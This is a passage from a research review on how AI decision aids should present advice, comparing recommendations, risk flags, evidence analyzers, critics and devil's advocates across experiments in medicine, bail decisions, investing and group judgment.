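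| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased model, prescriptive | Biased model, descriptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians: African-American v. white | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians: Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts: African-American v. white | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
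| Non-experts: Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Participants without AI showed no significant bias, although Adam and colleagues caution that stating a man's race and religion outright may not trigger the prejudices that a name or an accent would. All four disparities were significant when the biased model gave prescriptive advice, but none were when it gave descriptive flags. The unbiased model produced no significant disparity with either wording.

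Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct for the model's bias. But they analyzed each group separately and did not report a test of the difference between the wordings. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show that the groups differ.

The published confidence intervals allow an approximate test. Among clinicians, the disparity for Muslim men was about 1.9 times as large with prescriptive advice as with flags (p ≈ 0.03), and among non-experts it was 2.1 times as large (p ≈ 0.003). For African-American men, the ratios were 1.4 (p ≈ 0.25) and 1.5 (p ≈ 0.07), and chance could explain both. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the wording changed religious bias and weaker evidence that it changed racial bias.

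A second set of odds ratios measures how strongly the model's output influenced people. Each ratio compares the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it, or flagged the call, with the odds when the model did not.

| Participants | Unbiased, prescriptive | Unbiased, descriptive | Biased, prescriptive | Biased, descriptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
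| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Flags from either model had no detectable influence on non-experts. These participants probably avoided the model's bias by ignoring its output, and they would have ignored a good model's output too. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags, though apparently less than to its recommendations (the same approximate test gives p ≈ 0.07). They did not respond to the biased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians were using advice selectively, as designers hope, but the evidence that they responded differently to the two models' flags is borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

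It is also unclear which feature of the flags weakened their influence. The two kinds of message differed in content as well as tone, since one described a danger and the other recommended a response. Participants in the descriptive groups also saw a message only on flagged calls, while those in the prescriptive groups saw advice on every call. The instructions had already linked violence to the police, so the step from seeing a flag to deciding what to do was unusually small. Participants may have taken "flagged for risk" as a weaker claim than "you should call".

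No later experiment in medicine seems to have repeated the comparison directly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies from a May 2025 search, each with at least 30 health professionals using AI. Only one of them, the crisis-call experiment, compared prescriptive with descriptive advice.

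### Bail in Kentucky

Courts provide evidence from real decisions. After an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Many courts give judges a statistical estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Some also give them a recommendation based on that estimate. Courts often introduce both together, so it is usually impossible to tell which one changed the judges' decisions.

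Kentucky gave judges a risk score before it added a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this difference in timing to study about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. The state's algorithm was a 12-question checklist, far simpler than a modern machine learning model. For instance, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. A court employee told the judge over the phone whether the total meant low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24), and the judge decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring.

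The recommendation added a policy judgment to the score, because the legislature used the cutoff to tell judges it wanted them to be more lenient. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend among high-risk defendants. This was an increase of about half from the baseline of 31%. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended against it.

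Some of this increase might have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them, where previously this had been optional. Albright therefore looked at cases around the cutoff between risk scores of 13 and 14, where defendants are similar but only those below the cutoff get the recommendation. Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because judges heard that their risk was "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is the difference of 6.2 percentage points.

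That estimate is still too high if some judges ignored risk levels before the law. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed release rates by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points on a baseline of 16%, an increase of 30 to 40%. Albright's 2024 version put the increase at 50%. The newer range does not account for sampling error, which may be considerable because there were less than three months of data from before the law.

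A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had a risk score of zero, so the judge learned nothing new from the label "low risk". Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Cover for the decision-maker

If the judges learned nothing new about the defendants, something else must have changed their decisions. Albright proposes that the recommendation gave them cover. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake. A judge who requires money bail, and so keeps a harmless person in jail, has made a mistake that nobody can observe. In Albright's model, judges weigh these costs to themselves and require money bail when

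chance of misconduct × blame for releasing > chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail and staying in jail. If the blame for a bad release is 10 units and the harm of detaining someone is 3, the expected blame from release is 2 and the expected harm from requiring money bail is 1.5, so the judge requires bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame to 7 units, the expected blame falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, although neither probability has changed. Albright told McKay (2025), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

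The same logic makes it riskier to go against a harsh recommendation. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match his risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judges who face partisan elections, found that they followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. This fits the idea of cover, though judges who fear bad publicity might detain more high-risk defendants before an election even without a recommendation.

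The Kentucky results show that the recommendation did more than convey risk, but not that blame was the reason. The recommendation came from a state law, and some judges may have followed it because they felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes. Judges who departed from it also had to give a reason. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even a small effort can discourage people from departing from a default. A hospital AI's recommendations are not backed by a legislature, so they might influence doctors less than Kentucky's influenced judges.

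The effect on how many people went to jail is less certain. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk assessments in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding about the first bail decision, because some defendants who avoided money bail after the law could have paid it before.

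### Who owns the decision

The Kentucky cutoff was a value judgment about how much risk to accept in order to keep fewer people in jail. The philosopher Jannik Zeiser argues in *Owning Decisions* (2024) that every recommendation contains such judgments. He imagines Susan, a recruiter who cares about diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. An AI recommends candidates to her, but she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against other qualities. If she follows its recommendation, her choice reflects priorities she never endorsed, even if the AI has every fact right.

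Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*, meaning that the decision is formally Susan's but does not express her values. Blame is a separate question, because Susan might deserve it for relying on the tool carelessly even though the values behind the decision are not hers. The gap remains even if the AI's priorities happen to match hers, because she can't endorse priorities she doesn't know.

He considers three remedies. The first is to make the AI's values visible so that the user can accept or reject them, but current methods of explanation mostly show which inputs affected the output, not why those inputs should count. The second is to let users adjust the AI to their own values. The third is to have the AI only describe the situation. If a model classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous", the doctor still has to weigh whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone.

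Zeiser concedes that the third remedy is incomplete, because descriptions depend on value judgments too. Developers choose what to predict, which data to collect and what standard of fairness to apply. A flag for violence also needs a threshold, as a sepsis alert does. Even a plain percentage depends on what the developers counted as the outcome. Kentucky's score counted both a missed court date and a new arrest as "pretrial misconduct", though a judge might consider one much worse than the other.

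Descriptions by language models can also change with the wording of the question. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave language models high-stakes decisions and framed the same probabilities as either gains or losses. The framing rarely reversed the advice, but it often affected whether the model made a recommendation at all. The models also rated the risk higher when the decision was framed in terms of losses. A user of such a model may therefore get a description with one wording and a recommendation with another, without the designer having chosen either.

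The argument about ownership is strongest when the decision-maker's own judgment is supposed to count, and weaker for judges, who are not supposed to apply a private view of how much risk is tolerable. Kentucky's legislature was arguably right to state its view openly, since the alternative was a different cutoff for every judge. Zeiser leaves room for this reply by saying that whether a gap is a problem depends on how much individual agency matters for the task. A recommendation with a published cutoff may also be easier to dispute than a risk score with unexplained assumptions.

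### Turning a risk into an action

A person shown a risk figure still has to decide what to do about it, and busy people may do that badly or not at all. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital in the Netherlands that tested the same model both as a risk figure and as a recommendation. The model estimates a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, which anesthesiologists can reduce by giving drugs in advance. In the first study, the hospital randomly assigned 79 physicians, who treated over 12,000 patients, either to see the predicted probability on screen or to work as usual. Those who saw it prescribed more preventive drugs, but their patients were no less likely to have nausea and vomiting.

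In the second study, the screen also recommended a treatment. Physicians' decisions improved, and this time fewer patients became ill. The recommendation may have helped by reducing the effort of deciding. In interviews and a survey from the first study, physicians said that using a probability took considerable effort, especially for a decision they normally made by intuition, and that a recommendation might make it easier.

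However, the second study compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the recommendations instead of randomizing them, so other changes over time could have contributed to the result. Of its 42 attending physicians, 34 had also taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have prompted them to prescribe more. Still, the finding is consistent with older research on decision support. *A national clinical decision support infrastructure* summarizes an analysis of 70 randomized trials of electronic and paper systems, in which systems that gave recommendations instead of only assessments were more likely to improve care (p = 0.0187).

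Time pressure should make the missing step even harder. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim et al., 2025) tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers on simulated cases of badly injured children. A voice described each case, and participants had limited time to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery, both or neither. In some cases they had no AI. In others, a display summarized the findings and marked abnormal vital signs. In the rest, the display did the same and, once the voice had finished, added a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

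| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Information v. no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendation v. no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |
| Information and recommendation v. information | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) |

Only the display with recommendations did significantly better than no AI, and it took no extra time. But the two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recommendations are better than information.

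The recommendations may not explain the whole advantage either. In a third of the decisions with that display, participants answered and moved on before any recommendation appeared. When participants chose their final answer while the voice was still speaking, they were correct 64% of the time with that display and 55% with information alone, although the two displays were still identical at that point. Some of this gap arises because people who later corrected a wrong answer are not counted among the early answers. But correct recommendations led to only 15 such corrections, so differences between the cases, or chance, probably contributed too.

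The providers disagreed about the recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, and several found it useful to stop and think when the AI disagreed with them. Twelve ignored the recommendations. One surgeon objected that many such decisions "are based on values and not data", which is close to Zeiser's point. Others worried that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal trouble if they overrode the AI. The law may treat a single recommendation differently from a display of information. A junior surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency because they assumed its training reflected the best standard of care, even though they had "no idea how accurate it is".

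## Laying out evidence for and against each option

A surgeon who fears contradicting an AI's recommendation could instead use an analyzer, which lists the evidence for and against each diagnosis or treatment without recommending one.

Much of the research on this design goes back to Tim Miller, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the word-puzzle study. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, both with a record of excellent judgment. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives you the evidence for and against it, and leaves the decision to you. At one of Miller's talks, more than 100 people said which friend they would rather consult, and only three chose Bluster.

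In Miller's view, most decision aids resemble Bluster, even when they explain their recommendations. The explanation gives reasons for the recommended answer and against the others, so a doctor who suspects a different diagnosis learns nothing about the evidence for it.

### What the person enters and what the AI returns

Miller illustrates hypothesis-driven support, which he calls "evaluative AI", with a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The AI highlights three of seven possible categories as likely. The doctor clicks on the one she wants to test, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a typical color, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of color). She can test melanoma in the same way before she decides.

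The design follows research on how experts reason. In *abductive reasoning*, people explain puzzling facts by thinking of possible causes, looking for evidence that supports or rules out each one, and settling on the cause that fits best. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found that experts use intuition to come up with a few likely explanations and then test them one at a time.

Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists which suggests that testing an idea matters most. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. Hypothesis-driven support helps a doctor test her own first idea, whereas a recommendation replaces that idea with the model's answer, and she then has to work out why the model produced it.

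Miller proposes this design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The design also does not help with value judgments, such as how much risk justifies antibiotics.

### Turning a model's output into evidence

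A model that predicts house prices or diseases does not automatically produce a list of pros and cons. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, generated one with a measure called the *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose 60% of patients with sepsis have raised lactate, compared with 15% of similar patients without sepsis. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, 1.39, is the weight of this evidence for sepsis. If 40% of patients with sepsis have no fever, compared with 80% of those without sepsis, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is −0.69, which counts against sepsis. For a patient with raised lactate and no fever, the weights add up to about 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so the two findings together double the odds of sepsis. This assumes that lactate and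 fever vary independently within each group.

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge from six features whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. A third, the hypothesis-driven group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction.

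| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence on a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth. By this measure, the group with evidence on all three prices did significantly better than both others. Its members followed far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation, but they also missed more correct ones. (Over-reliance here means choosing the same wrong price as the model, so it leaves out other mistakes.)

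The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about six of the 12. That gave people many errors to avoid, which favors any design that reduces over-reliance.

### Three roles and two levels of accuracy

Ma and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of an AI acting as a recommender, an analyzer and a devil's advocate, and they also varied the AI's accuracy. Their 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 80% right. Half of the groups worked with a strong model that was correct on 18 of the 20 items (90%), and half with a weak one that was correct on 13 (65%). The screen showed the model's accuracy. Participants answered each item, saw the AI's contribution and then gave a final answer.

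All three interfaces used the same word scores. For each category, a standard explanation program picked the ten words in the item that most influenced the model and scored each as evidence for or against that category.

- The recommender named the category that the model rated most probable and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyzer had a tab for each category, with the words for and against it, and marked two of the three categories as likely.
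- The devil's advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's own answer and marked one alternative to consider. It did this even when the model agreed with the participant.

| Outcome | With the strong AI | With the weak AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | Recommender significantly better than both other roles | Analyzer best, but significantly so only against the devil's advocate |
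| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyzer | Lower with the analyzer and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |
| User experience | More satisfaction and trust with the recommender and the analyzer; the devil's advocate was more demanding than the analyzer | Most sense of autonomy with the analyzer, which people were also most willing to keep using |

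Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could change roles from case to case, recommending when its confidence is high and analyzing when it is low. The results for the strong AI support recommending when confidence is high. The case for analyzing when confidence is low is less certain. People with the weak AI followed fewer of its errors when it analyzed than when it recommended, but they were not significantly more accurate.

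The over-reliance figures for the strong AI are particularly uncertain. That model was wrong about only two items, so each participant had two chances to over-rely on it, and each of the six groups had just over 20 participants.

The task was also unlike a medical decision. Little was at stake, and participants could read the whole news item, so the highlighted words showed what had influenced the model but added no facts. In a hospital, an analyzer might point out a laboratory result that the doctor had overlooked. Participants also answered before seeing the AI's output, so the experiment measured how each role changes a judgment that someone has already made, whereas Miller's design is meant to help people while they are still forming one.

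### Comments on a person's own plan

News items have a correct category, but a good investment depends partly on what the investor wants. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that recommends investments with one that comments on the person's written reasoning. The 21 participants, most of them experienced, managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, choosing among 31 diversified stock funds. They first invested $10,000 without AI, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each assistant, in random order.

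Both assistants used GPT-4o. *RecommendAI* had a button that produced a list of funds to buy or sell. With *ExtendAI*, participants wrote down their plan and their reasons, and the assistant returned the text with comments inserted in bold. Its instructions were to point out gaps without recommending particular funds. One participant had planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds. He read that the two had different focuses and that holding both would spread the risk, which he had not considered.

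| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent | 17.5 | 8.6 |
| Mental effort score | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Participants who said it gave new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Participants who found it helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Confident before seeing the portfolio's performance | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing it | 67% | 43% |

Portfolios became slightly better balanced across countries with ExtendAI and across industries with RecommendAI. These differences were small compared with the variation between participants, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests because the study was exploratory. The difference in time was much clearer, as participants spent more than eight minutes just writing their plan for ExtendAI. They also looked at more funds with ExtendAI (20 on average, compared with 13 for RecommendAI).

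Many people who used RecommendAI were confident at first and disappointed later, which Reicherts and colleagues interpret as a form of over-reliance. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a short paper about the same experiment, adds that participants tended to blame RecommendAI for poor results and seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions with ExtendAI. However, the researchers invented the later market prices, so satisfaction also depended on which funds happened to do well.

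ExtendAI helped most when people were still making up their minds. Those who already had a detailed plan often kept it, and one admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". This is a problem for Miller's argument, because the anesthesiology trainees who did best were looking for evidence against their idea. People who like their plan may skip such evidence even when an AI shows it to them.

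Miller's audience had preferred Prudence almost unanimously. After using both assistants, 11 participants preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

### What each kind of information does to a physician's reasoning

An analyzer can offer many kinds of evidence. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues studied eight kinds of AI information for treating sepsis, including a recommendation. They first joined six intensive care teams in four hospitals on morning rounds and interviewed clinicians about the day's hardest cases. Then 25 physicians in specialist training thought aloud while choosing treatments for four complex patients from real records. Each physician saw AI output for three of the patients, on a different screen each time.

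The treatments were intravenous fluids, diuretics (which remove excess fluid) and vasopressors (which raise blood pressure). For each patient, the AI found similar past patients and derived all eight kinds of information from their records.

| Information | What it did to physicians' reasoning | When it was of little use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features shared with similar patients | No visible effect | Throughout; physicians were looking for anomalies |
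| Unusual features | Sent them back to findings that conflicted | Before they had formed their own impression |
| Risk score | A moderate score favored trying a small treatment and watching the response; a high or low score could make them surer of a plan | When it predicted death and they were thinking about another goal, such as stopping vasopressors |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Helped them choose between plausible plans, or prompted a new explanation | When they could not make sense of the difference |
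| How often other clinicians chose a treatment | A rare choice made them reconsider; a common one reassured them | When too few similar patients had received the treatment they favored |
| Whether other clinicians agreed on one treatment | Agreement settled close choices; disagreement suggested that several were acceptable | When they thought other clinicians intervened too readily |
| Mention of a treatment | Made them consider it | When it was unrealistic for the patient |
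| Recommended treatment | They accepted it if it fitted their assessment, adjusted it, or found reasons to reject it | When it conflicted with their assessment and they simply dismissed it |

The unusual features affected treatment indirectly, by prompting physicians to investigate. For one patient, the AI flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, but a recent scan described in her notes had found no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked into the contradiction, concluded that her heart could cope and became willing to give more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a liter.

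Physicians saw little use for evidence for and against each option when hospital protocols already told them what to do, such as starting antibiotics and fluids at the first suspicion of sepsis. In those cases, they wanted the AI only to confirm that they were following the guidelines. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary from doctor to doctor, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw a treatment. One clinician called a specialized unit "an evidence-free zone".

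Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were good, and more experienced doctors might reason differently. Most screens also combined several kinds of information, so the table depends partly on the researchers' interpretation of what physicians said aloud.

### Time and effort

People may not think evidence is worth the time it takes to read. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this with 375 people in Germany. Each participant estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6.

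People took about 41 seconds per estimate both without AI and with a bare recommendation. They took 56 seconds with evidence for and against, and 57 with evidence plus a recommendation. A fifth group, who had to click a button to see the evidence, took 52 seconds. The extra time seems to come from reading the evidence, not from lacking a recommendation. This would explain why Le and colleagues found no difference in time, since their recommender group also had evidence to read. Benk and Miller likewise found that people were slower with hypothesis-driven support than with a bare recommendation, and no more accurate.

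Kornowicz found no significant differences in accuracy either. The group that could request evidence had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, which is close to the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence for all four strangers. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, while those who could request evidence mentioned 1.6. The group that could request evidence may have been leaving some of the thinking to the AI, which hypothesis-driven support is supposed to prevent.

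The study was not a full test of Miller's proposal. The question had only two possible answers, so participants didn't need to come up with hypotheses, and four estimates per person give a noisy measure of accuracy. The model was also barely better than people alone, so they had little to gain from its evidence.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, agrees with Miller that the effort can be worthwhile when the decision-maker is accountable and has time to explore. These conditions exclude much of emergency medicine, including the blood transfusion decisions in the trauma experiment.

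### Correct answers that people miss

A doctor who never thinks of a disease won't ask for the evidence on it. Participants using ExtendAI noticed this problem, and one wished for "a fresher input" than comments on their own suggestions. Miller's screen reduces the problem by highlighting likely diagnoses, but that brings back part of what he wanted to remove. Any shortlist can also leave out the right answer, and the analyzer in the news experiment marked only two of the three categories.

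People can fail to pick out the right answer even when it is on the screen. This problem appeared as under-reliance in the house-price experiment and as lower accuracy with the strong news model. How much it matters depends on how often the AI is right.

One remedy in Miller's research agenda is to let the doctor choose first and have the AI intervene only if it disagrees strongly. The physicians treating sepsis also sometimes benefited from information they had not requested, such as the flag about heart valve disease. Doctors would lose that benefit if the AI showed only what they asked for.

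### Steering through the choice of evidence

Showing people a model's evidence can push them toward its answer almost as directly as a recommendation would. If all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the largest total weight of evidence. Anyone who adds up the bars on the screen will therefore arrive at the model's prediction, even though the designer left out the recommendation.

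This happened with one of the 12 houses. The correct answer was "high", but there was strong evidence against it, and all the evidence about "medium" was positive. Every participant in the hypothesis-driven group chose "medium".

Designers can also influence decisions by selecting or adapting the evidence. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm that adapted a language model's analyses nudged people toward more accurate predictions about income and reoffending. The same method could presumably nudge people toward whatever answer the designer preferred, and people would see no recommendation that might make them suspicious.

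Merely mentioning an option can lead physicians to consider it. One of the patients in the think-aloud study may have had excess fluid, and every AI screen for him mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these screens, 12 considered starting the drugs, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered starting them.

In Sivaraman and colleagues' larger sepsis treatment experiment, which compared a recommendation with lists of options, the lists also swayed physicians' choices. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose those treatments in 15.6%. The increase was about as large for poor options as for good ones. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A list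 of options differs from evidence on each, but both leave the final choice to the physician, which did not protect physicians from bad advice in this experiment.

Evidence on every option still has an advantage over a bare recommendation because it can show how close the alternatives are. When two house prices had similar support, participants noticed that the model's evidence was inconclusive and turned to the features they considered most important.

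However, a recommendation does not always stop people from thinking. In the sepsis treatment experiment, seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One spent more time on the case because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

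## Challenging, questioning and arguing against the person

The physician who felt watched had received only a recommendation, but designers can also build an AI to judge a person's decision openly. The person gives an answer or a plan, and the AI points out a fault, argues the opposite, asks a question or presents a rival case. Researchers often call all of these designs "challenging" the person, but they differ in what triggers the challenge and how the person must respond. The table assumes that an emergency doctor has entered "dehydration" for a patient who may have sepsis.

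| Design | What triggers it | What the doctor sees | What she has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic | A fault in her plan | "You have ruled out sepsis without a lactate result" | Correct the fault or overrule the objection |
| Devil's advocate | Any answer, right or wrong | The case against dehydration | Defend her answer or change it |
| Questioner | A finding behind the AI's own output | "Would dehydration explain the fever?" | Answer, and draw her own conclusion |
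| Debate | A question with competing answers | One AI arguing for dehydration and another for sepsis | Decide which case is stronger |

An AI critic objects only when it finds a fault, so its objection is evidence that a doctor has made a mistake. An AI devil's advocate objects to every decision, so the doctor learns something only if its argument is good.

Suppose a person is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an AI critic objects to 15 of her 20 wrong answers and 8 of her 80 right ones. She is wrong in 15 of the 23 cases where it objects (65%) and 5 of the 77 where it doesn't (about 6%). A devil's advocate objects in all 100 cases, so the objection alone doesn't change the 20% chance that she is wrong. If its arguments make her abandon a tenth of her right answers, she loses 8, and she has to correct more than 8 of her 20 wrong answers to improve her overall accuracy.

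In general, if a is the share of her answers that are right, constant objection improves her accuracy only when

share of wrong answers corrected ÷ share of right answers abandoned > a ÷ (1 − a)

If an AI objects to every answer, a person who is right 80% of the time becomes more accurate only if she corrects her wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which she abandons her right ones. At 90% accuracy, she has to correct them at more than nine times that rate. Constant objection is therefore less likely to help people who are already accurate.

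### Critics that wait for a mistake

Programs that critique a doctor's plan are among the oldest medical AI systems. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale, built one called ATTENDING for anesthesiologists. The doctor entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and her own plan for the anesthetic. The program then described, in ordinary prose, the risks of her plan and any alternatives that might be safer. Perry Miller reasoned that doctors practice in different ways and remain responsible for the patient, so a program should start from the doctor's plan instead of replacing it.

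The best early test came from blood banks. Before a transfusion, technologists must identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donated cells. They use a table of test reactions to rule out candidates one at a time. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues built a program that let technologists do this work on a screen and interrupted them when a step looked wrong, such as ruling out an antibody without enough evidence.

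In their 1999 experiment, 16 technologists worked with the critic and 16 without it. Depending on the case, roughly 30% to 60% of those without it got the answer wrong. Those with it made no errors on the three cases it was competent to handle. The designers had chosen the fourth case because the critic's knowledge was inadequate for it. The group with the critic still made fewer errors on that case, but the difference was not statistically significant. That group also had a checklist of steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

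The result on the fourth case is encouraging because bad recommendations usually make people perform worse than they would alone. The technologists had to do the reasoning themselves, so they could rely on it when the program failed. A critic also catches an error at the step where it happens, when it is easiest to fix. But it needs an explicit description of what a faulty step looks like, which is easier to write for a blood bank than for an investment strategy.

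### When the client sees the correction

An AI that corrects an expert can embarrass the expert. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this from the client's side. In a simulation made of screenshots and messages, 157 participants played students planning a semester's courses with a human advisor. In half of the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor at first failed to notice. Then the advisor found the problem in a rule book, an AI found it when the advisor asked it to check, or an AI found it through automatic monitoring. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

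Students who had seen a mistake trusted the advisor less on every measure. The table shows how likely they were to use the same advisor again, on a seven-point scale.

| Who caught the advisor's mistakes | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The advisor, without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| An AI, at the advisor's request | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| An AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Students trusted the AI about as much when it had corrected a mistake as when there had been none to correct. The advisor appeared to lose less trust when an AI was involved, but the overall test for such a difference was not significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

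Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows people both that the process can recover from errors and that the expert needed correcting. Participants may also have had too little information to judge the AI, since it was never wrong and did not indicate how certain it was. If the pattern holds in medicine, a doctor has a personal reason to prefer a critic that reports to her privately, even when patients would benefit from knowing that something checks her work.

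### Devil's advocates in groups

The devil's advocate role comes from research on human groups, which tend to settle on an early favorite and stop considering alternatives. One remedy is to assign a member to argue against that favorite. In a 1986 experiment on business strategy, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to work together again.

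Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, showed that a person who really held a minority view stimulated more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate. The person playing devil's advocate may also worry about losing the group's acceptance.

An AI can argue against a group without risking its standing in it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Each group discussed eight criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years, with a separate AI model's prediction as advice. The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. It argued against either the advice or the group's initial majority, and it either posed three short criticisms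 at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone's analysis supported the position it opposed.

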